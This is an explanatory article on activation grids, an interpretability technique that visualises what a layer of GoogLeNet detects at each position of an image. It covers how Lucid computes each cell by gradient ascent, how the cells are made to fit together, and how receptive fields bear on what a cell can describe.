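# Activation grids: picturing what a neural network layer detects at each place in an image

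## What is an activation grid?

An activation grid shows what one layer of an image-recognition neural network responded to at each place in a photograph. The grid is made of small synthetic pictures, one for each place where the layer's detectors ran. Each picture would produce roughly the same response in the layer as the photograph did at that place. Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues introduced the method in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill. Activation grids are a tool of interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

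The standard example uses a photograph of a dog and a cat. The network is GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), a 2014 image classifier that scores every photograph against 1,000 classes, including "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". The method's code notebook, Lucid's *Activation Grids*, runs the photograph through the network as far as mixed4d, a layer a little past the middle, and reads the layer's response at 196 positions in a 14 by 14 grid. It then makes a small picture for each position and tiles the pictures in the same arrangement. The result keeps the photograph's rough layout, with swatches of ear, snout or fur in place of pixels.

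### The block of activations behind the grid

GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, so most of its layers consist of small detectors that run at every position of the image. Each detector has a set of weights, numbers learned in training, that stay the same at every position. The detector multiplies the values in a small window of the previous layer by these weights and adds up the products. It outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The output at one position is called an activation, and a detector run at every position is called a channel. For example, a channel that responds to floppy ears has large activations wherever the photograph has something like a floppy ear, and small or zero activations elsewhere.

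A layer has many channels. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built GoogLeNet (*Going Deeper with Convolutions*, 2014) from modules that run windows of several sizes side by side and stack the results. In the module that Lucid labels mixed4d, 112 channels come from 1 × 1 windows, 288 from 3 × 3 windows, 64 from 5 × 5 windows, and 64 from a branch that first takes the largest value in each neighbourhood. Each of these 528 channels has an output at 14 × 14 positions, so one photograph produces 103,488 activations.

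It helps to imagine these numbers as a three-dimensional block. Two of its axes, x and y, are position across and down the image, and the third, z, is the channel. There are three natural ways to cut it:

- By unit: a single number, the activation of one channel at one position.
- By channel: a 14 × 14 sheet of numbers, which records how strongly one detector responded everywhere in the image.
- By spatial position: a column of 528 numbers, which records how strongly every detector responded at one place. This column is the activation vector, written h.

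An activation grid divides a layer's activations by spatial position, and each cell represents the activation vector at one position. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues point out that many concepts can be present at one position, and that a view organised by position does not separate them. Dividing by channel separates the detectors, but a single score for a whole channel omits where in the image it fired. Individual units show both which detector fired and where, but there are far too many for anyone to look through.

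### From numbers to pictures

An activation vector is a list of several hundred numbers without units, so nobody can interpret it directly. Feature visualisation turns it into an image. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes how to do this by optimisation. The procedure starts with an image of random noise, calculates how to change it so that a chosen part of the network responds more strongly, makes that change, and repeats these steps many times. The chosen part can be one unit, a whole channel or an output class. For an activation grid, it is the mixture of channels that were active at one position. An alternative is to search a collection of photographs for those that activate the same detectors. *Feature Visualization* favours optimisation because it helps to separate what makes a detector respond from what merely tends to appear in the same photographs.

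A picture made in this way shows the proportions among the channels but not their overall strength. If every number in one activation vector is half the corresponding number in another, the two cells should get the same picture, even though the layer responded twice as strongly at one place as at the other. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the grid, in which the area of each cell grows with the magnitude of its activation vector. Cells where the layer responded weakly are smaller, so a reader is less likely to mistake a vivid picture for a strong response.

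The 2018 article also uses attribution, a score for how much one part of a network or an image contributed to an output. The article's interface scores every spatial position against all 1,000 classes and lays a compressed version of those scores over the grid, so that a reader can point at a cell and see which classes it contributed to most. The scores come from a simple approximation, and the researchers wrote that no attribution method yet seemed clearly right and that almost any other could replace this one in the interface.

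### What the pictures show at different depths

A photograph produces a different grid at each layer. GoogLeNet repeatedly reduces the spatial resolution from layer to layer. The sizes below are for a 224 × 224 pixel input and come from the architecture described by Szegedy and colleagues. The last column draws on descriptions of the same layers in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues, 2019).

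| Layers | Grid | Channels | What the pictures typically show |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a and mixed3b (early) | 28 × 28, or 784 cells | 256 and 480 | Textures and simple patterns |
| mixed4a to mixed4e (middle) | 14 × 14, or 196 cells | 512 to 832 | Single concepts that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves or water |
| mixed5a and mixed5b (late) | 7 × 7, or 49 cells | 832 and 1,024 | Combinations closer to the output classes |

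The finest grids have the least recognisable contents. An early grid has hundreds of cells, but most of them show something like a stripe or a patch of texture, and someone who had not seen the photograph might struggle to say what was in it. A late grid has only 49 cells, but each may show a large part of an animal.

The contents change from layer to layer. Carter and colleagues found that sand and water appear as separate concepts in mixed4c, where both count towards the class "sandbar", but appear together in one picture by mixed5b. In mixed4d, they found separate parts of a "fireboat", namely windows, a crane and water. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in a Google blog post that shares the Distill article's title, describe a progression for the dog and the cat from simple combinations of edges, through rich textures and three-dimensional structure, to ears, snouts, heads and legs.

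These descriptions are people's interpretations of pictures, and they come from a favourable case. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues chose GoogLeNet for their demonstrations because its units seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not know why. The article's notebooks let anyone try the techniques on other networks, where the pictures may be harder to describe.

### Heatmaps, dictionaries and atlases

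An activation grid is a picture of what a neural network layer detects at each place in an image. The more familiar heatmap, or saliency map, highlights the regions that contributed most to the network's answer, but it doesn't show what the network found there. If a dog's ear is highlighted, the network may have responded to the shape of the ear, the texture of the fur, or the edge between the ear and the background, and the heatmap looks the same in each case.

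Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues criticized the usual heatmaps for using pixels as the unit of explanation, since a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it and a change in brightness or contrast alters it. They also objected that such a heatmap covers only one class at a time and doesn't let the reader examine any point further. Some heatmap methods, such as Class Activation Mapping, do use a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), but they project their scores back onto the photograph, so the reader still can't see what the layer represented at each place.

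The grid, by contrast, contains no information about any class unless an attribution overlay is added. It looks the same whether one wants to know why the network answered "Labrador retriever" or why it did not answer "tiger cat".

A semantic dictionary is closer to the grid, and the same article introduced both. It pairs each channel with one ready-made picture. Lucid's notebook for semantic dictionaries uses the same dog and cat at mixed4d. When the reader points at a place in the photograph, the notebook shows the pictures for the four strongest channels there, each with a bar for the size of its activation. Those pictures take a few hours to compute, but only once, because a channel's picture does not depend on the photograph. The grid's pictures do depend on it, so the program has to compute them again for each new image.

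The dictionary shows the detectors separately, but only for one position at a time and only four of the 528 channels. The grid covers the whole image and uses every channel, but it blends them, so you can't tell from a cell with both ear and fur in it whether one channel or twenty were responsible.

Both use pictures instead of words. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues argue that words leave out too much detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several channels that could all be called floppy-ear detectors, but they appear to differ in how droopy or long the ear is and in what surrounds it. Other channels may respond to things that have no common name.

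An activation grid shows a network's response to one image. An activation atlas, the subject of the article by Carter and colleagues, uses the same kind of picture for averages of activation vectors from a million photographs, so it shows the range of things the network detects in general.

### Where the method came from

The pictures in an activation grid derive from DeepDream, the Google project that became famous in 2015 for filling clouds with birds and dogs. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) took an ordinary photograph, picked a layer, and altered the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had detected. Lower layers brought out strokes and simple ornament, and higher layers brought out whole objects. They also generated pictures of single classes from noise, which helped show what a network had learned about each class. One network's dumbbells had a muscular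 arm attached, possibly because none of its training images showed a dumbbell without one.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* credits Alexander Mordvintsev with building the first interface demonstrations that same year, which combined feature visualisations with activations. In early 2017 Chris Olah generalised the work and added attribution, and Katherine Ye prototyped the early interfaces for attribution by position. The article appeared in Distill on 6 March 2018, with notebooks and Lucid, the software library behind them. Development of Lucid has since stopped. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, lists its last code change in February 2023 and marks the repository as archived. Lucent, a port of Lucid to the newer PyTorch framework, has an adapted version of the activation-grid notebook in its *Notebook Library*.

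Other researchers have since tried different ways to turn a layer's response back into an image. *FeatInv* (2025), for example, gives a layer's whole map of activations to a diffusion model, which is a type of image generator. An activation grid instead treats each position's vector as a separate target.

### Two claims that a grid invites

Someone who sees a floppy ear in the right place on the grid for the dog and the cat, and knows that the network answered "Labrador retriever", will probably conclude that mixed4d detected a floppy ear there and that the network gave its answer because of the ear. It is easy to infer the second conclusion from the first, and Olah and Satyanarayan present them together, saying that the network detects the ear and that this raises the probability of the Labrador class.

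The pictures in a plain activation grid support claims about what a layer detects, but not about how the network reaches its answer. To make the grid, the code in Lucid runs the photograph through the network as far as the layer mixed4d, records the activation vectors, and then optimises small images against those vectors at the same layer. It doesn't use any later layers, so replacing their weights with random ones would leave the grid unchanged but make the network's answer meaningless. Anything a grid shows about the decision has to come from attribution scores.

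*VITAL* (2025), a paper on feature visualisation, includes an example of the difference between detecting something and using it. In one block of a network, one neuron is highly active on an animal's ears and another on the background, but only the ears are relevant to the neuron under study, according to a relevance score. Because that score is itself a form of attribution, the example is more an illustration of the difference than proof of it.

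The picture in each cell of an activation grid is generated from noise to produce a response similar to the layer's activation vector at that position. The vector records the layer's state there, but as *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) points out, it does not directly show which structures in the input produced that state. A cell may look like an ear because there was an ear in the photograph, or because ears are one of several things that would have activated the same channels.

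Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues raised versions of both worries themselves. They asked whether units keep a consistent meaning from one image to the next, whether feature visualisation depicts that meaning accurately, and, separately, whether anyone should trust the available attribution methods. Checking the pictures requires finding out what else sets off the same activations, while checking the attribution scores requires changing the activations to see whether the network's output changes.

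## How is the picture in each cell computed?

Gradient ascent, a step-by-step optimisation method, produces each picture. Each step adjusts a small synthetic image and is meant to raise a score for how well the layer's response to that image matches its response to the photograph.

The score compares two activation vectors from the same layer, v from the photograph and h from the small image. While the program runs, v stays fixed and h changes along with the small image.

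### From noise to a picture

Lucid's notebook for activation grids contains a simple version of the program and an improved one. The simple version handles the photograph of the dog and the cat like this:

1. Record v at each of the photograph's 196 positions in mixed4d.
2. Create 196 images of noise, each 48 pixels square, and pair each of them with one v.
3. Run the small images through the network to the same layer and read off h.
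4. Score each small image by the dot product h·v. To get it, multiply each channel's activation in h by the same channel's activation in v, and add up the products.
5. Calculate the gradient of the score, which gives the effect of a slight change to each part of the image, and change the image in the direction that raises the score.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until 1,024 rounds are complete. Then trim two pixels from each edge and tile the pictures in a 14 by 14 arrangement.

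The finished grid is 616 pixels wide. The network's weights stay the same while the program computes the grid. Training a network also uses gradients, but it changes the weights instead of the images.

If x stands for the small image and ε for the size of a step, the plainest form of step 5 is:

x ← x + ε × (gradient of h·v with respect to x)

The vector v helps determine whether the program brightens or darkens each pixel. Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for ears and one for fur, and the photograph produced v = (3, 4). Suppose also that brightening a certain pixel by one unit would raise the ear activation by 2 and lower the fur activation by 1. The gradient for that pixel is 3 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = 2, so the program brightens it. If the photograph's fur activation had been 8, the gradient would be 3 × 2 + 8 × (−1) = −2, and the program would darken the pixel. Each channel influences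 the picture in proportion to its activation in the photograph, so a channel with zero activation has no influence.

The starting noise is faint. In a port of Lucid that is also named *Feature Visualization*, the initial values are random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01, so nearly everything in the final picture comes from the optimisation.

The program works for any v, including one that no single photograph produced. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) grouped similar activation vectors from many photographs and used feature visualisation to picture both the individual vectors and each group's average.

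### The whole image or only its centre?

The small image has its own grid of positions, each with an h. Mixed4d has one position for every 16 pixels in each direction, so a 48-pixel image has 3 × 3 positions before any padding. The program could score all nine or only the middle one.

The grid notebook uses a scoring function named "direction" without giving it a position. In Lucent, the PyTorch port of Lucid, the function of that name has no position setting. A separate function, "direction_neuron", scores a single position, by default the centre. Lucent's *Native Objectives* documentation page explains that the equivalent function for a single channel averages over every position. An activation grid therefore almost certainly uses the average of h·v over the whole small image.

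The code for activation atlases makes the other choice. Lucid's *Simple Activation Atlas* reads h only at the centre of the small image.

Averaging the score tends to fill a picture with copies of the same thing, because an ear activates the ear channel wherever it lies in the image, and a second ear raises the average further. According to Lucent's documentation, a feature should repeat when the score is an average and appear once when only the centre counts. Several ears in a cell therefore don't necessarily mean that the photograph had several ears there.

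### Keeping the picture legible

If the program adjusts pixels directly without other constraints, the result looks like noise. It consists mostly of fine patterns that mean nothing to a person, although the layer responds to them strongly. *Feature Visualization* compares these patterns to adversarial examples, images that fool a network with changes a person would hardly notice.

Nobody fully understands why the patterns form, but part of the cause seems to be how networks reduce resolution. Some layers move their window several pixels at a time, and pooling layers combine neighbouring values into one. When the program traces the gradient back through these layers, some pixels receive much more of it than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern. Each step adds a little of that pattern to the image.

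Lucid counters this partly by having the program build the image out of waves and adjust the strength of each one, which mathematicians call working in the Fourier basis. Broad waves form large areas of light and dark, while narrow waves form edges and fine texture. Lucid scales the waves so that a step of a given size changes the broad ones more than the narrow ones, which makes fine patterns build up more slowly.

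Lucid treats colour in a similar way. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured this correlation in the training images and used it to define three colour components that vary independently. Lucid adjusts those components, then converts them to red, green and blue values.

These changes affect the route the program takes from the noise, so it may arrive at a different picture. They don't rule out any image, because waves can add up to any picture, and they don't change any image's score.

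The other remedy is to alter the small image at random before each step. The program slightly shifts, resizes and rotates it, then calculates the score for the altered copy. A fine pattern that raises the score only when it lines up exactly with the layer's windows loses its effect after a shift of a pixel or two, but an ear stays recognizable. Over hundreds of steps, the image therefore develops an ear rather than the fine pattern.

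Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of the images in *Feature Visualization* by running the program for 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, changes in size of up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees. The atlas notebook uses larger changes, rotating images by up to 20 degrees and shrinking them to as little as two thirds of their size.

Lucid's tutorial gives an idea of how much each remedy matters. It visualises single channels of mixed4a under different settings and prints the score after 512 steps:

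| Setting | Channel | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No random alterations | 476 | 2,420 |
| Shifts of up to 2 pixels | 476 | 1,853 |
| Padding, shifts, resizing and rotation | 476 | 1,196 |
| Program adjusts pixels directly | 2 | 809 |
| Program adjusts waves and independent colours | 2 | 1,191 |

Each score comes from one run, so a small gap would mean little, but these gaps are large. The full set of random alterations cuts the score by about half because it removes the most effective and least legible patterns. Adjusting waves and independent colours raises the score by almost half, presumably because the program gets further in the same number of steps. A legible picture is therefore far from the strongest stimulus the program could find.

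Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't tell whether the waves merely speed up the search or also favour certain kinds of picture. The score keeps improving very slowly with more steps, so a long enough run on pixels might eventually produce the same picture. But the waves seem to reduce fine patterns even without any other remedy.

Other programs constrain the picture by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image after every step. This removes noise, but it also weakens real edges. A stronger constraint is to train a second network to generate realistic images and search only among the images it can produce. The pictures then look much more like photographs, but it's hard to know which details come from the layer under study and which from the generator. *VITAL* matches the distribution of features in the picture to that in 50 real images.

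Lucid's constraints are weaker than a generator's. Its pictures look stranger, but more of their content comes from the layer.

### What "best" means

The picture in each cell is an attempt at a local optimum, an image that no small change would improve. A very different image might be a better picture of v, but the program would never find it because it only makes small changes that raise the current image's score.

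The picture also depends on what people chose for the score (the dot product), the material (waves), the range of random alterations, and how long the program runs. Different choices would give a different picture for the same v, and different starting noise alone might too.

The grid notebook's output shows that the images do not quite reach even a local optimum. Their total score, summed over all 196 images, fell during the second half of the run, from about 338 million after 512 steps to about 319 million after 1,024, probably because the random alterations make the score vary from one step to the next. The notebook keeps the final images even if earlier ones scored higher.

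The atlas code has an option to reduce the role of luck by running the whole process several times from different noise. For each picture, it keeps the attempt with the highest final score, though this is still only the best of a few attempts.

### Matching v or reproducing it

A picture with a high dot product doesn't necessarily reproduce v. Suppose again that v = (3, 4). A picture with h = (3, 4) reproduces v perfectly and scores 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25, but a picture with h = (6, 8) scores 50. The program maximizes the score, which has no upper limit of its own, so it makes the active channels as strong as the constraints allow.

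Rathore and colleagues describe feature inversion, which Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, as reconstructing the input from the network's representation of it. The program searches for an image whose activations h are as close as possible to the recorded activations v by minimising a distance such as |h − v|². If v = (3, 4), then h = (3, 4) is a perfect match, with a squared distance of 0, and h = (6, 8) is worse, with a squared distance of 3² + 4² = 25. Mahendran and Vedaldi also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels to keep the reconstruction smooth.

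The two methods also differ in how they treat channels that were inactive in the photograph. If we add a third channel, for grass, v becomes (3, 4, 0). A picture that activates the grass channel strongly, with h = (3, 4, 50), has the same dot product with v as a picture with h = (3, 4, 0), because 50 × 0 = 0. Under feature inversion, the picture with h = (3, 4, 50) has a squared distance of 2,500 from v. A cell in an activation grid can therefore contain things that the layer did not detect in the photograph, without lowering its score.

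The terms are easy to confuse because researchers don't use them consistently. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* calls its technique feature inversion, although its score is a modified dot product and has no target value either.

### Giving the angle more weight

Carter and colleagues modified the dot product because they found it helpful to put more emphasis on the angle between h and v. Two vectors point the same way if their channels are active in the same proportions. The usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

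cosine = (h·v) / (|h| |v|)

Here |v| is the length, or magnitude, of v, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For v = (3, 4), it is √(9 + 16) = 5. The cosine is 1 if the entries of the two vectors are in the same proportions and 0 if the vectors share no active channels.

A score based on the cosine alone would have a drawback. It ignores how strongly the layer responds, so a picture that barely activates the right channels could get full marks. Carter and colleagues instead multiply the dot product by the cosine, n times over:

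score = (h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (|h| |v|)ⁿ

If n is 0, this is the ordinary dot product. Larger values of n penalise a wrong angle more heavily. The table gives the scores of three possible pictures for v = (3, 4):

| Picture's activations h | Cosine | Dot product (n = 0) | n = 1 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| (12, 0) | 0.6 | 36 | 21.6 | 4.7 |
| (30, 0) | 0.6 | 90 | 54 | 11.7 |

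The picture with h = (12, 0) activates the first channel strongly but does not activate the second at all, though the second was stronger in the photograph. Its dot product is still higher than the exact match's, 36 compared with 25. With n = 1, its score drops to 21.6, below the exact match's 25. A more extreme picture, with h = (30, 0), scores higher than the exact match even with n = 1, and it takes a higher n to bring its score below the exact match's.

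The modified score also discourages irrelevant content. In the earlier example with the silent grass channel, the score for h = (3, 4, 50) drops from 25 to about 2.5 when n = 1.

Lucid's atlas code uses n = 4. It also keeps the cosine factor from falling below 0.1, probably so that the optimizer still has a gradient to follow at the start, when h and v point in very different directions. The grid notebook uses the ordinary dot product without the cosine factor, so nothing in it discourages a lopsided h.

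Carter and colleagues made one further change, called whitening. Some channels are highly active for almost any photograph, and some tend to be active together. In a plain dot product, these channels can dominate the picture even when their activations are unremarkable. Whitening corrects for this using the layer's activations for a large set of photographs. From these, the code computes a matrix that records how large each channel's activations usually are and how the channels vary together, then multiplies v by the inverse of that matrix.

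For example, suppose two channels vary independently, with average squared activations of 100 and 4. If v = (10, 4), the first channel is more active, but 10 is a typical value for it, while 4 is twice the typical value for the second. Whitening divides the entries by 100 and 4, which gives (0.1, 1), so the picture now mainly shows what the second channel responds to.

Whitening therefore shifts the picture's emphasis from what was large in the response to what was unusual about it. Carter and colleagues reported that whitening can improve the pictures, but they didn't yet fully understand why. The grid notebook doesn't use whitening.

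### Why the picture leaves out strength

The dot product explains why a picture shows only the proportions among the channels. Multiplying v by any positive number c multiplies every candidate's score by c:

h·(cv) = c(h·v)

If one image scores higher than another for v, it also scores higher for cv, so the same image is optimal for both. This also holds for the formula with the cosine, because c appears n + 1 times in the numerator and n times in the denominator, which leaves a single factor of c.

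Doubling v hardly changes the steps towards the optimum either. *Feature Visualization* and the atlas notebook both use Adam, a standard optimisation method that divides its steps by a measure of the gradient's recent size. Doubling v doubles the gradient without changing its direction, so Adam mostly cancels the effect.

*Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same relationship between v and the gradient. Apart from a scaling factor, the gradient is linear in v, so each channel contributes to it separately. This makes it possible to run the process backwards and solve directly for the mixture of channels that a finished image comes closest to optimising.

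Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues scaled the area of each cell by the magnitude |v| in the version of the grid that shows strength. The magnitude is 5 for v = (3, 4) and 10 for v = (6, 8), so the first cell should have half the area of the second, with sides about 71% as long. The code in the grid notebook leaves out this step and draws every cell at the same size.

### Making the cells fit together

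The simple program optimises each of the 196 images independently, and Lucid's notebook points out that the results often clash. If v represents a dog's snout, it may not determine which way the snout faces, so neighbouring cells can show snouts pointing in opposite directions. Another Lucid notebook describes the same problem in a series of pictures that should change gradually. Eyes jump around from one picture to the next, which hides the smaller differences the series is supposed to show.

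The simple program can also run out of memory, because it puts all the small images through the network at once. There are 196 of them for mixed4d and 784 for an early layer such as mixed3a.

The improved program makes the pictures match by having similar cells share part of their image. It finds similar cells using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table without negative numbers by adding together a few patterns in different amounts. Neither the patterns nor the amounts can be negative.

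In an activation grid, the table has one row for each position and one column for each channel. Here is a tiny version with four positions and three channels. The last two columns give the amounts that NMF might find for two patterns, A and B:

| Position | Ear | Fur | Grass | Amount of A | Amount of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
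| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Pattern A is (2, 1, 0), a mixture of ear and fur, and pattern B is (0, 0, 3), which is only grass. Position 1 contains A twice, and position 4 contains A and B once each.

Real activations don't fit together so neatly, so the program searches for patterns and amounts that come close to the original table, usually by minimizing the squared errors. For mixed4d, the notebook uses six patterns. This replaces 103,488 activations with 1,176 amounts and 3,168 pattern entries, so some detail is lost.

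The ban on negative numbers suits this layer because its activations are never negative. It also prevents one pattern from cancelling out part of another. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues found that the ban made the patterns seem more independent and meaningful, but less efficient at representing the activations. They also used the patterns as units of explanation, whereas the grid program uses them only to determine which cells should share material. The patterns describe a single photograph, so the program must compute new ones for each photograph.

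Lucid rescales the amounts so that the largest for each pattern is 1. It then creates one shared image for each of the six patterns, as well as one individual image for each cell, and combines them like this:

cell's image = 0.7 × individual image + 0.5 × (sum of the shared images, each multiplied by the cell's amount of that pattern)

In the tiny example, position 4 has rescaled amounts of 0.5 for A and 1 for B. Its picture would be the sum of 0.7 times its individual image, 0.25 times the shared image for A, and 0.5 times the shared image for B.

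The program optimises the individual and shared images at the same time. If a snout facing left begins to form in a shared image, it appears in every cell with a large amount of that pattern. Each of those cells can then raise its score more easily by improving the snout than by replacing it with one that faces right. Sharing makes matching pictures easier to find, but according to a comment in the code, every cell could still become any image because it has its own complete set of parameters.

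Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already combined shared and separate images to make pictures that blend from one channel to another. Lucent also includes an older alternative, which penalises differences between neighbouring images in a series. According to its documentation, this penalty may now be obsolete, since sharing works well without it.

To save memory, the improved program puts only 64 randomly chosen small images through the network at each step. Over 1,024 steps, the program picks each cell about 334 times on average, compared with 1,024 updates per cell in the simple version. Each batch also updates the shared images whose patterns appear in its cells. In practice, nearly every batch should update every shared image.

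Sharing slightly weakens the rule that the strength of a cell's response doesn't affect its picture. The program adds up the scores of all the cells in a batch, so a cell with twice the magnitude has twice the influence on the shared images. Each cell's optimum is still the same, since its individual image can compensate for the shared ones. But for a cell with a weak response, the optimization may reach a different local optimum than it would have for that cell alone, because stronger cells with the same pattern have already shaped part of its picture.

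Neighbouring cells in a grid therefore look alike partly because of how the grid is made. NMF doesn't use the cells' positions, because the program first turns the grid into a list of 196 vectors. But an ear or a patch of fur usually covers several neighbouring positions, so their vectors are similar and their pictures use the same shared images. If the fur in a row of cells all lies in one direction, that direction may come from a shared image, and the fur in the photograph may lie differently. The pictures also depend on the number of patterns, and six is only the notebook's default.

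Comparing the activation vectors at two positions, for example by the cosine between them, is a safer way to tell how similar the layer's responses were. The simple program provides another check because its cells share nothing, but differences in layout can then make two similar responses look unrelated.

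## Which part of the image does a cell describe?

A cell in an activation grid can depend on much more of the photograph than the square beneath it. People naturally read the cell as a description of that square because the grid has the same layout as the photograph. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a grid as one picture for each patch of the image, and mentions that the patches overlap. In mixed4d they overlap almost completely. The cells are 16 pixels apart, but a change to any pixel in a region 363 pixels wide can alter a cell's activation vector, and the photograph is only 224 pixels wide.

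### From one position back to the pixels

Researchers call this region the receptive field of a position. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the field's width from each layer's window width, k, and its stride, the distance the window moves from one position to the next.

width = 1 + the sum, over all layers, of (k − 1) × (the product of all earlier strides)

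For example, a window three values wide takes in one neighbour on each side. In the first layer, this adds 2 pixels to the receptive field. In a later layer, where neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart in the image, the same window adds 16.

When a network branches, as GoogLeNet does in every module, the field is as wide as the widest one produced by any route through it. In GoogLeNet, the widest field always comes from the route through the 5 × 5 windows. The table follows that route, using the window sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues list, and leaves out the 1 × 1 windows because they don't widen the field.

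| Layer | Window | Stride | Spacing of its inputs (pixels) | Adds | Field so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7 × 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Max pooling | 3 × 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Second convolution | 3 × 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Max pooling | 3 × 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 27 |
| mixed3a | 5 × 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 5 × 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 91 |
| Max pooling | 3 × 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 107 |
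| mixed4a | 5 × 5 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 171 |
| mixed4b | 5 × 5 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 235 |
| mixed4c | 5 × 5 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 299 |
| mixed4d | 5 × 5 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 363 |

Only 64 of the 528 channels in mixed4d have the full receptive field of 363 pixels. The 288 channels with 3 × 3 windows and the 64 in the pooling branch have a field of 331 pixels. The 112 with 1 × 1 windows have the narrowest field, 299 pixels, which is still wider than the photograph.

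A cell near the middle of the grid can therefore respond to anything in the photograph, while a cell in the corner can respond to about two thirds of it. The receptive fields of two neighbouring cells share 96% of their area, so the sharp divisions in the grid don't correspond to any division in the layer's input.

The centre of the field may not lie under the middle of the cell either. The centres are 16 pixels apart, like the cells, but the position of the first depends on how each layer treats the edge of its input. If every layer extends its input equally on both sides, the centres fall at pixels 0, 16, 32 and so on, half a cell up and to the left of the middle of each cell.

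The size of the pictures is also misleading, because their width is a setting in the code and doesn't indicate how much of the photograph contributed to the response. Each of Lucid's 48-pixel images is three times as wide as the spacing between cells but has less than 2% of the area of the full receptive field. If part of the response to the dog's ear depended on the dog's body 80 pixels away, the picture would have no room for a body at that distance. It would have to produce the same activations with something closer or fail to produce them.

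### How influence falls off with distance

The calculation so far gives the largest region of the image that could affect a cell. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed that pixels within this region have very unequal influence. They measured a pixel's influence by the gradient of the response with respect to that pixel. The effective receptive field is the part of the region where this influence is not negligible.

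Central pixels have more influence because more routes connect them to the output. Take a single row of pixels and three layers with windows three values wide. The field is seven pixels wide, and the numbers of routes from those seven pixels to one output are:

1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

With equal weights, the middle pixel has seven times the influence of the outermost ones. As the number of layers grows, the pattern of influence approaches a bell curve, or Gaussian. For n layers with windows of width k, equal weights and a stride of 1, its standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). With 20 layers of width 3, that is about 3.7 pixels in a field 41 pixels wide. With 80 layers, it's about 7.3 pixels in a field 161 pixels wide. Quadrupling the depth makes the full field about four times as wide but only doubles the width of the region that has most of the influence.

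The proof applies to simplified networks, so Luo and colleagues also measured trained ones. The most relevant one was trained to label street scenes, and its output positions were 16 pixels apart, the same spacing as in mixed4d. Its full field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards, which was still less than a third of the full width.

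If the same proportion held for mixed4d, most of the influence on a cell would come from a region about 110 pixels, or seven cells, across. This is a rough guess because the two networks have different designs, but GoogLeNet does have many routes with small fields. A route that uses only the 1 × 1 windows in every module has a field 43 pixels across, and a route that uses only the 3 × 3 windows has a field of 203.

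Later measurements found the same concentration in other networks, though its degree depends heavily on the network's design. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) measured how much each pixel in 50 photographs, enlarged to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, contributed to the central position of the last layer. *FFNet* (2024) applied the same procedure to other networks. The table gives the share of the image covered by the smallest central rectangle that holds half, or 99%, of the total contribution.

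| Network | Area with 50% of the contribution | Area with 99% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| Swin-B | 3.6% | 41.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7.9% | 64.6% |
| RepLKNet-31 | 43.2% | 98.6% |

In ResNet-101, which relies on 3 × 3 windows, half the contribution comes from a central square about 183 pixels wide. The 51 extra layers of ResNet-152 hardly enlarge it. RepLKNet-31 has windows up to 31 × 31, and its contributions come from nearly the whole image. GoogLeNet's windows are small, so its grids should be closer to those of the ResNets than to those of RepLKNet-31.

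The effective field also grows with depth. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured it in ResNet-50 over 5,000 photographs and found that it grew from one stage to the next by about the same factor as the spacing between positions. In such a network, a cell in a late grid depends on a larger part of the photograph than a cell in an early grid, but that part spans roughly the same number of cells in each grid.

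All these figures are averages over many images or many random networks. The gradient depends on the photograph as well as the weights, so the effective field of a particular cell may be lopsided or unusually wide. The gradient also measures the effect of slight changes to single pixels, so it may overestimate or underestimate the effect of removing a whole object.

### Cells near the border

A window at the edge of a layer extends past the last value, so networks usually add a border of zeros, called padding. GoogLeNet subtracts the average colour from its input, so in the first layer the padding is equivalent to a border of that colour. In later layers, it is equivalent to a border where no detector responded.

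The activation vector of a cell near the edge therefore partly reflects this artificial border, so Carter and colleagues avoided edge positions when collecting activation vectors for *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*.

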